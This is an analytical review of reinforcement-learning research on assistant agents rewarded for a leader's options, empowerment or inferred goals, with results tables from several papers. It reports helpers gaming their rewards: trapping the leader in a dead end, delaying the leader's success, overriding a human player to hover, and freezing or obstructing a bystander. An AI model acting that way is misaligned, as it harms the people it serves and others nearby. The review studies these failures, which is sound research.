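The helper was doing what its reward favoured when it kept the leader out of the passage. Suppose the leader has an entropy of 1 bit per step in the open and 0 in the passage. With γ = 0.7, keeping the leader out indefinitely gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 bits, and letting it in gives almost nothing. With a longer horizon of 12 steps, a leader in the passage has time to walk out again, so its measured options stay high. Blocking the entrance also removes the passage's cells from the count.

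Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their helper with Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), an earlier method that rewards a helper for increasing the leader's empowerment. The table shows the settings relevant to the comparison.

| Helper's reward | Door test | Dead-end test |
|---|---|---|
| Options measure, long horizon, γ = 0.7 | Opened the door | Kept clear |
| Options measure, short horizon, γ = 0.7 | Did not open it | Blocked the leader |
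| AvE, horizon 1 | Did not open it | Kept clear |
| AvE, horizon 3 | Opened the door | Blocked the leader |
| AvE, horizon 12 | Did not open it | Blocked the leader |

AvE did not pass both tests at any of these horizons, but the options measure passed both with a long horizon. This is a real advantage, but it comes from pass-or-fail results on two small maps with one apple each, so it doesn't show that the options measure is better in general.

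The choice of settings is a bigger worry. The researchers could tell that the long horizon was right because they knew where the apple was. A designer who doesn't know the leader's goal can't check whether a helper at the entrance to a passage is protecting the leader or trapping it. A long horizon is a sensible default, but the right length depends on the size of the environment. Even 12 steps would be too short for a leader at the far end of a 30-cell passage, because it couldn't get out in that time.

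The dead end is also the kind of trade that Turner's theorem doesn't settle. The leader gives up options by walking into the passage because the apple is there. Any purposeful action gives up some options for a goal. For example, someone who boards a train has far fewer places to go for the next hour than someone who stays on the platform.

### Collecting apples together

The two larger tests used only the third measure, the entropy of the leader's next action, because estimating where the leader might be many steps ahead took too much computation.

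One test environment was level-based foraging, a grid game in which two agents can collect an apple only by standing next to it on different sides at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained two agents together on a shared reward for each apple. They then froze one agent as the leader and paired it with a new helper whose only reward was the entropy of the leader's next action. They compared this helper with one trained on the true reward, measuring how well each pair foraged.

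The options helper did about as well as the one trained on the true reward. This is more surprising than the door result, because cooperating here takes precise timing and there is no obvious reason for a leader to become less predictable when someone joins it at an apple. Possibly, a leader without a partner stays beside its apple and repeats the same action, so the entropy of its actions is near zero. Once the helper arrives and they collect the apple, the leader can head for any of several others. If so, the measure worked because this leader had learned to wait in place, and a leader that wandered while waiting would have given the helper the opposite signal.

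The leader had also learned to forage with a cooperative partner, so its habits already suited a partner that knew the task. Woodward and colleagues' fruit helper had trouble when people with different habits replaced the leader, and the helper rewarded for leaving options open was not tested with people.

### Protecting the leader in a game of tag

The other test was a game of tag in a continuous two-dimensional space. Pursuers earn a reward for catching the leader, and the leader gets a penalty when they do. Both sides learned to play first, and the leader's policy then stayed fixed while a team of helpers joined the game and trained. The helpers' reward was the entropy of the leader's next action, with a small penalty for leaving the area. Franzmeyer and colleagues counted how often the pursuers caught the leader in each episode.

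The leader was caught less often with these helpers than with no helpers, helpers that moved at random, helpers trained only on the penalty for leaving the area, or even helpers trained on the leader's own penalty for being caught. The last comparison supports the paper's most striking claim, that a helper can do better by ignoring what the leader wants than by training on it directly.

### Is a dense substitute better than a sparse truth?

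Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the density of the reward signal. The leader's penalty is sparse, so a helper that blocks a pursuer gets no immediate credit, but the measure of the leader's options can rise as soon as the pursuer turns away.

This is plausible, but density can't be the whole explanation, because a dense signal can also be misleading. In *ColorGrid*, the helper still did poorly despite the hints from the blocks. A dense signal helps only when it usually rises and falls with the thing it replaces.

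The comparison also gave the options helper information that its rival lacked. In both larger tests, the program computed the options reward from the leader's own policy network instead of estimating the leader's behaviour by watching it. The leader had trained for a long time on its true reward, so its action probabilities already reflected which positions were dangerous and which directions led to safety. The options reward carried some of that knowledge, much as the clip comparisons in Knox and colleagues' study carried participants' knowledge of where the goal was. The helper with the true penalty had to learn all of this from the catches alone.

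A fairer test would separate the two causes. One comparison would give the other helper a dense signal with the same kind of knowledge, such as the leader's own estimate of the value of each position. If that helper did better, it would mean that the true reward worked poorly for training only in its raw form. A second comparison would make the options helper estimate the leader's probabilities from behaviour. The paper offers density as a hypothesis, and the tag result is consistent with it but does not rule out other explanations.

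Estimating the probabilities from behaviour is difficult because a small sample makes the entropy estimate too low on average. Suppose the leader is equally likely to move in four directions, so the true entropy is 2 bits, and the helper has seen it leave a certain cell twice. The two moves have a 1 in 4 chance of being the same, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and a 3 in 4 chance of differing, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.75 bits. Places the leader has seldom visited will seem to offer few options, and a helper trained on such estimates may steer the leader toward places it has visited often. A network that generalizes across similar states would reduce the error, but the estimates would then depend on how well it generalizes.

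People don't have a policy network to read, so this step must work before the published results can be applied to a human leader. Even in simulation, the learning has been fragile, and a 2023 attempt to reproduce it failed.

### When the leader knows what it wants

A more basic problem with the third measure is that the entropy is low both when a leader has no alternatives and when it knows exactly which action it prefers, because its next action is predictable in either case.

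The leader is again on open floor with four free directions, but now something it wants is just to the north. It moves north with probability 0.97 and in each other direction with probability 0.01. The entropy of its next action is about 0.24 bits, compared with 2 bits for a leader that doesn't care where it goes. The other three directions are still open, so the count of reachable states is still four and the first measure is unaffected. By the third measure, however, this leader is almost as badly off as one in a dead end.

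Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, those probabilities arise when moving north is worth about 4.57 more than any other move. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the action values, not on how high the values are. If moving north is worth 10 and every other move is worth 5.43, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If all four moves are worth −10, it is 2 bits. A helper rewarded for next-action entropy therefore earns more when the leader is in the second position, even though every move there is worth less to the leader than any move in the first.

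In principle, the reward favours a helper that keeps the leader undecided. The helper could do this by removing whatever the leader was heading for, or by keeping the leader away from places where one action is clearly right.

The tag result is evidence that this needn't happen, but tag is a favourable case. A leader with a pursuer close behind has one good direction to run in, so its entropy is low when it is in danger. When no pursuer is near, it has little reason to prefer any direction, so its entropy is high. In tag, then, high entropy coincides with safety, which is what the leader wants. In a game where the leader had to reach a distant exit, the same helper might protect it from pursuers and then obstruct it on the way out.

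Foraging is a harder test of the measure, because the leader has targets and heads for them. The helper still succeeded, so the measure can work with a purposeful leader. But the leader's entropy was probably lowest while it waited for a partner, in which case the helper had little to gain by interfering.

The dead-end test comes closest to the objection, since the leader wanted something in a place with few options and the helper could keep the leader away from it. The helper blocked the leader when the horizon was short and the discount factor was high, while the settings that worked used much longer horizons. In a grid world, a one-step horizon is equivalent to next-action entropy. Franzmeyer and colleagues then used this one-step measure in both larger tests because it took less computation, but those games didn't give the helper the same opportunity to do harm.

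A designer could avoid the problem by computing the entropy for an imaginary leader that moves at random from the real leader's position. The leader would then no longer look trapped just because it knows what it wants. But the measure would contain no information about the leader's preferences, so it would count fifty bare cells as fifty good options. The helper would also lose whatever it had gained in tag from a policy that already accounted for where the danger was.

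## Two 2023 tests of the options reward

Two short reports examined the options reward in September 2023. Both were entries in the Agency Foundations Challenge, a research competition open to beginners that lasted about two weeks. Work done this quickly can show that a problem exists or that an idea deserves a proper test, but it is weak evidence of how well a method works in general. Failed experiments are especially hard to interpret because a coding error can look like a flaw in the method.

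### A maze with one key and two doors

*Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* tested helpers in the two-door room, where the leader can't reach its goal until the helper fetches the key and opens a door.

The leader is a planner, not a trained network. At each step it tries out many random sequences of moves, concentrates on variations of the best ones, and takes the first move of the winning sequence. The best sequence keeps the leader closest to the goal, counting rows and columns and ignoring walls. The planner also assumes that the helper will stay still. Because the distance ignores the wall, moving to the goal's row probably counts as progress even when both doors are shut, which would show the helper which door to open.

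The helper receives a low-resolution colour image of the room with the goal removed, and some versions also receive a few recent frames. PPO trains the helper for one million steps, and its reward is minus the leader's distance from the goal. The method makes no explicit assumption about how the leader chooses, but the leader's way of planning stays fixed. The measure of success is the length of an episode, which ends when the leader reaches the goal or after 1,000 steps.

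The helper learned to assist without seeing the goal, but more slowly than a helper that could see it. Short episodes don't prove that it was inferring the goal from the leader's movements, because it could simply open both doors if the key still works after opening one. The researchers don't say whether it does.

### Why the options reward may have failed

In another experiment, the leader's goal was usually in the top row, and the researchers compared the distance reward with the options reward from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. The helper trained with the distance reward learned quickly, but with the options reward, episodes stayed close to 1,000 steps throughout training. The researchers had expected the options reward to do better and suspected that their own implementation was at fault.

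Exploration can't have been the whole problem, since the helper trained on distance found the key and the door by trial and error in the same maze. The cause is more likely the options reward itself or how the researchers computed it. They didn't test any of the several possible explanations.

The options reward may not have increased until the helper used the key, but that alone can't explain the difference in results, because the distance reward has a similar weakness. Fetching the key doesn't bring the leader any closer to its goal. In the original grid tests, the program estimated the leader's future by assuming that the helper would stay where it was. That worked for a door with a switch, because a helper standing on the switch keeps the door open. If the maze used the same estimate, a helper holding the key next to a closed door would score no better than one that had never picked it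 up.

One such cause, which the researchers don't discuss, is that the episode ends when the leader succeeds. The distance reward is a penalty at every step, so a helper trained on it benefits from finishing early. The options measure is never negative, so finishing early cuts off the helper's reward. Suppose the leader's options measure 2 bits per step behind the wall and 3 bits once the right door is open, and the leader then reaches its goal in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the helper's total reward is about 200 if it keeps the door shut and about 29 if it opens it. Knox and colleagues found the same bias against finishing when every estimated advantage was too high. The original door test may have avoided this bias, because its state recorded whether the leader had eaten the apple, which suggests that episodes continued afterwards.

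A helper that kept the leader waiting would then have learned to earn its reward. The researchers reported how long episodes lasted but not how much options reward the helper earned, so their result doesn't distinguish such a helper from one that learned nothing.

The leader's planner is another possible cause. The options measure assumes a Boltzmann-rational leader, but the planner picks the best sequence it has found. If its moves are fully predictable, their entropy is zero whether the doors are open or shut. In practice the random search makes its moves vary a little, but this variation is a poor measure of how many routes are open.

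The settings could also be responsible, since Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper opened its door only with some horizons and discount factors. The maze report gives neither the horizon nor the version of the measure. The original helper also had an easier learning task. It kept a table of values for exact positions and trained for 300,000 steps in episodes of 25, which gave it 12,000 attempts. A helper in the maze that never succeeds gets only about 1,000 attempts in a million steps and must learn from images.

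Running the maze code on the original door test would be a simple check for a coding error. Without that check, the result casts doubt on whether the options reward works easily in new environments, but it doesn't show that the reward can't work in the maze.

### Hidden gifts

Standard algorithms can fail at key-and-door tasks even when the reward is correct. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) put two agents in a 4 × 4 grid. Each agent has its own door, but they share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors are open within 150 steps. To earn the shared reward, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Dropping the key is a *hidden gift* because an agent that finds it can't tell whether the other one left it there.

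The researchers tested nine algorithms, including PPO and several designed for cooperation. With every algorithm, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Some learned to open their own door and then keep the key, while others stopped dropping the key entirely and seldom opened even their own door. Telling the agents whether they were holding the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Adding each agent's own last action to its input helped only with a plain policy-gradient method, and the PPO agents still failed.

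In the later, published version, Malenfant and Richards also tried changing the reward. A bonus for dropping the key after using it made the plain policy-gradient agents learn faster. A penalty for holding on to the key made them avoid the key, much as the penalty for wrong blocks made helpers in *ColorGrid* avoid all blocks.

The main difficulty is that the larger reward depends on what the other agent does with the key, and that agent's behaviour keeps changing as it learns. An agent on its own can learn to fetch a key and open a door, although deep Q-learning never succeeded in more than half of episodes. Malenfant and Richards derived an extra term for the policy gradient to account for the other agent's changing behaviour. Their most stable version uses only the agent's own policy, and it made cooperation more reliable.

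The maze is easier in this respect, because the leader always plans the same way and the helper doesn't have to open a door of its own first. The study makes it less surprising that a helper failed in a small maze, but it doesn't explain why the distance reward succeeded there and the options reward did not.

### When one goal is rare

A helper that trains mostly with leaders who want the top row may learn to open the upper door for everyone. The maze researchers tried to prevent this with *minority-corrected resampling*, which replays unusual starting conditions more often. The program stores the starting positions and goals of past episodes, then compresses and reconstructs the goals using principal component analysis, which summarizes data with fewer numbers. Rare goals tend to be reconstructed less accurately, so the program uses the reconstruction error to measure rarity. Some new episodes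 then begin from a stored start, chosen with probability proportional to the exponential of its error.

For example, if nine stored goals have an error of 0 and a tenth has an error of 2, the program picks the tenth 45% of the time instead of 10%.

The researchers took the best helper from each kind of training and tested it for ten episodes with goals mostly in the top row and ten with goals mostly in the bottom row.

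| Training | Success, goals mostly in top row (common in training) | Success, goals mostly in bottom row (rare in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 0% |
| With resampling | 40% | 70% |

The gain on the rare goal is too large to attribute to chance in the test episodes. If the two helpers were equally good, a gap of seven successes to none would occur about once in 300 such comparisons. The loss on the common goal could easily be chance. The test also covers only one helper of each kind, so another training run might give different results.

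It's also unclear whether the resampled helper learned to watch the leader. A helper that ignores the leader and opens one door per episode can only do better on one goal by doing worse on the other, so its two success rates add up to at most 100% if the two tests mirror each other. The resampled helper's rates add up to 110%, but with so few episodes, that is too close to 100% to show whether it learned to watch the leader.

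Resampling also requires a goal label for every stored episode, and it can only replay goals that have already come up. The labels are easy to get in a simulator, but with people, the designer would first have to find out what the unusual ones wanted.

The researchers began another experiment to test whether changing the leader's goal during an episode would keep a helper from becoming overconfident. They placed the goal inside a corridor. They expected the helper to block the corridor if the goal never moved, so that the leader couldn't wander away from the goal, and to leave the way clear if the goal kept moving. Instead, the helper mostly stood still, which they attributed to the constant penalty for distance. They switched to a sparse reward but ran out of time, so the idea remains untested.

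### Options that are useless or out of control

The other competition entry, *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), is mainly an argument. It gives two reasons not to measure a person's power by the number of states they can reach.

One objection is that the count includes options nobody wants. A million new ways to suffer, or to rearrange the sand in a desert, would increase it by a million. This resembles Thorstad's objection about states that differ only in the number of sheep counted.

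The example of suffering is less of a problem for the entropy version of the measure, because a Boltzmann-rational leader rarely chooses terrible options. Suppose a leader with β = 1 has two equally good options, and a helper adds a million others that are each worse by 20. The number of options rises from 2 to 1,000,002, but the entropy of the leader's choice rises only from 1 bit to about 1.03. The sand example is more of a problem, because a leader that doesn't care how the grains lie may end up with any arrangement, which raises the entropy too.

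The other reason is that a person may be able to reach a state without being able to aim for it. Someone who can't solve a Rubik's cube could still reach any of its positions by some series of turns. A helper could therefore raise the count by making the world more chaotic. Entropy doesn't solve this. If a floor is so slippery that each step takes the leader in one of four random directions, the leader's next position has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as if the floor were dry and the leader were equally likely to choose any of the four.

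The entry illustrates useless options with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A helper has five steps left to push a box that a human can't free alone. If it pushes the box into a large room, the human can then move it to 8 positions. If it pushes the box into a corridor, the human can move it to only 2 or 3. A helper that counts options chooses the room, even though the targets are in the corridor and the human can never get the box from the room to the corridor.

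This is a constructed example, played by hand, and no helper was trained on either objective. Like the dead-end test, it shows that more options can be worse for the leader, but not how often a helper would face such a choice.

### Weighting options by possible goals

The proposed alternative asks how well the leader would do at each goal it might turn out to have:

Σ p(U) × (expected value of U if the leader pursues U)

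Here U is a possible utility function, which scores outcomes as a reward function does, and p(U) is the probability that U turns out to be the leader's. This measure is close to Turner and colleagues' definition of power, but it uses the leader's actual ability instead of the best possible policy, and the weights p(U) are meant to reflect what people might want. Options that nobody wants add nothing, and options the leader can't control add little. For example, a leader who wants to go in one particular direction succeeds every time on the dry floor but only 25% of the time on the slippery one.

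The formula also gives a helper a reason to wait, because it assumes that the leader will know its goal better later. Until then, a helper should avoid actions that rule out plausible goals. The entry includes a version of Sokoban in which each box must go to a target of its own colour, and the colour of some boxes stays hidden for the first two steps. If a box is equally likely to be either of two colours, pushing it to a target at once succeeds half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. Waiting two steps guarantees success, which is worth 0.81 with a discount factor of 0.9. In a demonstration, a small trained agent stopped in front of such a box until its colour appeared. The agent was playing alone. The author suggested adding a second player for it to assist, who would see the colours sooner, but did not have time to build this.

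The difficulty is choosing p. In the example with the large room, suppose the human can put the box in any of 8 places in the room or 3 in the corridor. If the helper thinks all 11 are equally likely to be the goal, choosing the room gives a 73% chance of success and choosing the corridor gives 27%, so the helper makes the same mistake as before. It chooses the corridor only if it thinks the goal is more than 50% likely to be there. The new measure does better here only if the helper already knows something about what the human wants.

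For now, the entry recommends a diverse set of goals with fairly even probabilities, which is the case where the example goes wrong. It suggests that people could submit their own utility functions as computer code, but notes that they might misstate them to gain influence. An AI system might also steer people toward goals that are easier to satisfy. One suggested safeguard is to limit how fast p can change, though p would then also be slow to reflect real changes of mind.

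Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a similar measure in more detail. A goal in their work is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each goal, a model of human behaviour, including people's limited rationality, gives the probability that the person would achieve it by trying. The person's power in bits is then

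log₂ Σ (probability of achieving the goal)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Take ζ = 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has a power of log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits. The entropy measure ranks them the other way round if both people choose at random, with 1 bit for the certain outcomes and 2 bits for the coin tosses.

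This deals with uncontrollable options, but useless ones remain a problem because every goal in the set counts equally. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, choose not to estimate what a particular person wants. They require only that every state belong to at least one possible goal, and suggest deriving the set from what language models have learned about human goals in general. They leave experiments to a companion paper. In the Sokoban example, if every box position is a separate goal, the room gives the human 3 bits of power and the corridor at most 1.6. If the only goals are "the box is on a target" and "the box is not on a target", the human can achieve either one from the corridor but only the second from the room, so the helper should choose the corridor.

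## Empowerment, goal inference and effects on bystanders

A slippery floor raises the options measure even though the leader can't choose where it slides. Empowerment is a related measure that leaves out results the leader can't control. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and several research groups have since trained helpers to increase the leader's empowerment instead of inferring its goal. One comparison of the two approaches adds a *bystander*, a third agent in the same environment whom the helper isn't trying to serve.

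### Influence instead of options

Empowerment is based on the mutual information between an agent's action A and a later state S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, and H(S′|A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term favours positions that lead to many different states, and the second favours actions with predictable results. If a leader on a dry floor is equally likely to move in four directions, the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. On the slippery floor it is 2 − 2 = 0 bits, because knowing which way the leader tried to go doesn't help predict where it lands.

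The mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes depends on how often the agent takes each action. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the largest value this can take under any policy. *Effective empowerment* uses the agent's actual policy instead, so a program can estimate it from observed behaviour.

| Leader's situation | States reachable in one step | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
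|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, four moves equally likely | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dry floor, leader moves north 97% of the time | 4 | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Slippery floor | 4 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Only one possible move | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When every action has a fixed result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so ranking positions by empowerment gives the same order as ranking them by that number. The two rankings can differ only when chance or another agent affects the outcome.

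Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the leader's action, so it has the same weakness as next-action entropy, which is low for a leader who knows exactly what it wants. This matters less if the leader's goal varies between episodes and the helper averages over episodes. A leader with four equally likely goals, one in each direction, moves in all four directions across episodes, and its effective empowerment can be close to 2 bits.

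### Freeing a trapped person

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared empowerment with goal inference in *AvE*. Heavy blocks trap a simulated person in a grid world, and a helper can move each block to an adjacent free cell. The helper sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. The empowerment helper assumes only that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell. The goal-inference helper keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it whenever the person moves. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

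| Helper | Person starts in corner: success | Steps | Person starts in centre: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Told the true goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

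Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the helper sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, and neither made further progress. An empowerment helper would move the block because the block restricts the person, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

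The failures depend partly on how the simulated person behaves. A real person would probably push at the block or walk around it, and a better inference method could treat waiting beside a block as evidence about the goal. The test also can't separate empowerment from counting options, because the program estimated empowerment by trying 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements.

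Du and colleagues also tested a helper with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The helper shared the controls and could override the player. It saw the player's last 20 inputs but not the landing site. Its training reward included the true reward for landing in the right place, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone. One version also received a small bonus for the variance of the lander's position across ten random simulations, a rough substitute for empowerment that is quick to compute.

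Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the helper made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control of the lander higher too, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions, so the study is weak evidence that the bonus preserves people's sense of control. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the helper overrode the player and hovered, because landing ends the lander's freedom to move even when the player wants to land.

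### Estimating influence from experience

Random simulations become less useful as the environment grows, because few of them resemble anything the leader would do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers and colleagues, replaces them with a learned estimate of effective empowerment, using a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR).

The future state in ESR is not a fixed number of steps ahead. The program picks the delay at random, with later states less likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average delay is about ten steps. Three neural networks each turn their input into a list of numbers:

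- φ takes the current state and both agents' actions;
- φ′ takes the current state and the helper's action, but not the leader's;
- ψ takes a future state.

Training is *contrastive*. The program takes a batch of real situations and the states that followed them. It adjusts the networks so that φ and φ′ each match ψ closely for the state that followed a given situation, and poorly for states that followed other situations. The match is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

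After enough training, the difference between the two matches approximates

log [ P(future state | state, leader's action) / P(future state | state) ]

up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. This is the helper's reward. Suppose the leader steps north and later reaches the stove. If the stove had a 40% chance of being the future state after a step north, but only a 10% chance averaged over all the leader's possible steps, the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the step made no difference, the reward is zero. Averaged over many steps, this gives the mutual information.

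The helper observes the full state and the leader's actions, and the method needs no model of how the leader chooses. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the helper to maximize the discounted total of the leader's influence. A helper that maximized this influence only at the current step, without looking ahead, did far worse.

The method's theoretical guarantee needs stronger assumptions. Besides a Boltzmann-rational leader and evenly spread goals, it requires that the agents can eventually reach every state and that the horizon is long enough. Then

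√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (leader's average reward)

where e is about 2.72 and the average reward lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1, an effective empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.54. With β = 10, it guarantees only 0.054. The bound also works in one direction only, since a leader with little effective empowerment may still earn a high reward.

Myers and colleagues measured success by the leader's reward. They first ran tests in Du and colleagues' grid world with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually performed about equally well, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did clearly better, while AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. Goal inference and a method that recovers the leader's reward function also failed on the harder grids.

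They then tested ESR in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. The leader was a network that imitated recorded human players.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR improved on the random helper by 21% to 40%, which is good evidence that it estimates something useful in an environment too complex for AvE. The results are weaker evidence against inferring rewards, because the reward-inference helper was not a strong baseline. It did no better than the random helper in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The comparison also doesn't include a helper trained on the true reward.

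In one game, the ESR agent waited for the leader to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the leader this way increases the effect of the leader's actions but may not be the quickest way to finish a dish. Myers and colleagues did not test ESR with people, and they acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants.

### Influence over things nobody wants

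Empowerment accounts for whether the leader can control an outcome, but not for whether it cares about that outcome. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the gap between empowerment and capability-based power can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. A helper can either unlock the routes to the goals or activate a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals.

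With the switches, the person can flip any of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories over three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the routes open, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A helper that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the switches, even though they leave the person unable to reach any goal.

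Effective empowerment handles this case better. A person who wants one of the goals has no reason to touch the switches, so their actual behaviour produces no influence there. With the routes open, it produces 2 bits of influence if the four goals are equally likely. But if the person flips switches out of boredom, the helper gets credit for that influence too under effective empowerment.

Mutual information also doesn't show when a helper gives people the wrong thing. Suppose one button opens the left door and another opens the right door, each working 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires and the person doesn't notice, every successful press opens the wrong door. The press still predicts which door opens as well as before, so the mutual information stays at 0.9 bits if both goals are equally likely, but the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero.

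These are constructed cases, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was swapped. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with the person's ability to attain goals was only 0.58.

A helper that maximizes empowerment in Klyubin's sense should offer a person as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham showed that their measure of power over goals instead favours a limited menu, because a Boltzmann-rational person picks the wrong item more often as the menu grows. With their recommended settings, the best menu has about e^β − 1 items, where β is the person's rationality parameter. This gives about 6 items at β = 2 and 19 at β = 3.

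### Adding a bystander

A helper that reliably benefits the leader may still harm someone else in the process. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds for measuring this. Each 5 × 5 layout contains a leader, a bystander, a helper, walls, and boxes that block movement. The leader and the bystander are programs that plan the shortest path to their own goals. Each earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The helper trains with PPO in episodes of 50 steps.

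The researchers trained two kinds of helper on the same layouts. The empowerment helper isn't given either agent's goal, and its reward at each step is an estimate of the leader's effective empowerment over the next three steps. The other helper is labelled "goal inference" but receives the leader's goal as input, and it is rewarded for getting the leader to that goal. The comparison therefore measures the side effects of pursuing a known goal, not the effects of guessing the goal wrongly, which caused the failures in AvE.

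*Bystander disempowerment* is the bystander's total discounted empowerment with a reference helper, which acts at random, minus its total with the trained helper. If the totals are 20 bits with the reference helper and 17 bits with the trained one, the disempowerment is 3 bits.

A theorem gives a condition under which the bystander ends up disempowered. It concerns actions by the helper that increase the leader's empowerment, now and later, while reducing the bystander's, such as closing a passage the bystander needs. The bystander ends up disempowered if the number of extra times the trained helper takes such actions, compared with the random helper, multiplied by the smallest loss each one causes, is greater than everything the bystander could gain from the helper's other behaviour. For example, five extra actions that each remove at least 0.4 bits cause a total loss of at least 2 bits,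 which outweighs a gain of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere.

This is little more than the statement that the bystander loses overall if its losses exceed its gains. It does show that the relevant quantity is how often a helper takes harmful opportunities rather than how many the environment offers, but it can't predict how often a given helper will take them.

Yang and colleagues tested 400 random layouts, 100 for each level of ability. The table shows the share in which the helper disempowered the bystander.

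| What the helper can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are about 5 percentage points, except for the 96% figure, which has a standard error of about 2. The two kinds of helper differed significantly only in the last two rows. The layouts were the same for both, so the larger differences must come from what the helpers were trained to do.

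Giving the helper more abilities did not always increase harm to the bystander. For the empowerment helper, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when it had no body and could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a helper has more ways to benefit the leader and so is less likely to harm the bystander by accident. The rate may also have fallen because a helper without a body can't block anyone's path.

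### Why one helper froze the bystander

The largest gap appears when the helper can freeze the bystander. The goal-inference helper repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the leader. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that this helper treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the leader's progress, and freezing removes the noise. The empowerment helper's reward comes from simulations in which the bystander moves at random. Because its estimate already allows for those movements, Yang and colleagues think this helper has less reason to stop them.

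The explanation is plausible but untested. A bystander that might step into the leader's path also lowers the leader's empowerment by making its future less predictable, so the empowerment helper should have some reason to freeze the bystander. That reason may be weak because the helper estimates empowerment over only three steps, while the goal-inference helper benefits from every delay it prevents over 50 steps. Training the empowerment helper with a longer horizon, or simulating the bystander's real path instead of random moves, would help separate these explanations. Freezing also carries no penalty, so even a small benefit to the leader encourages it.

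In the other settings, the researchers watched recordings from the layouts with the most disempowerment. The empowerment helper, when it could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them toward the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. The goal-inference helper, which had to keep working toward the leader's goal, didn't do this.

When the helper could also pull boxes, it moved some from the sides of the room in some training runs to form a narrow passage, and stood in it until the leader came that way. In a third layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The helper could have moved the box but left it there, because the leader's goal never appeared in that corner. The goal-inference helper did more harm here because it had no reason to open up space the leader didn't need, while the empowerment helper had some reason to open up any place the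 leader could go.

### How much the percentages show

Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the reference helper. A helper that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by luck, so a helper that does nothing disempowers the bystander by comparison, though few people would say it caused any harm. If the reference were a helper that does nothing, this layout would not count as a case of disempowerment.

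The random reference also matters in the freezing condition, because a random helper sometimes freezes the bystander, which lowers the standard the trained helpers have to meet. This may partly explain why the empowerment helper's rate was lowest in this condition, and it makes the 96% for goal inference more striking.

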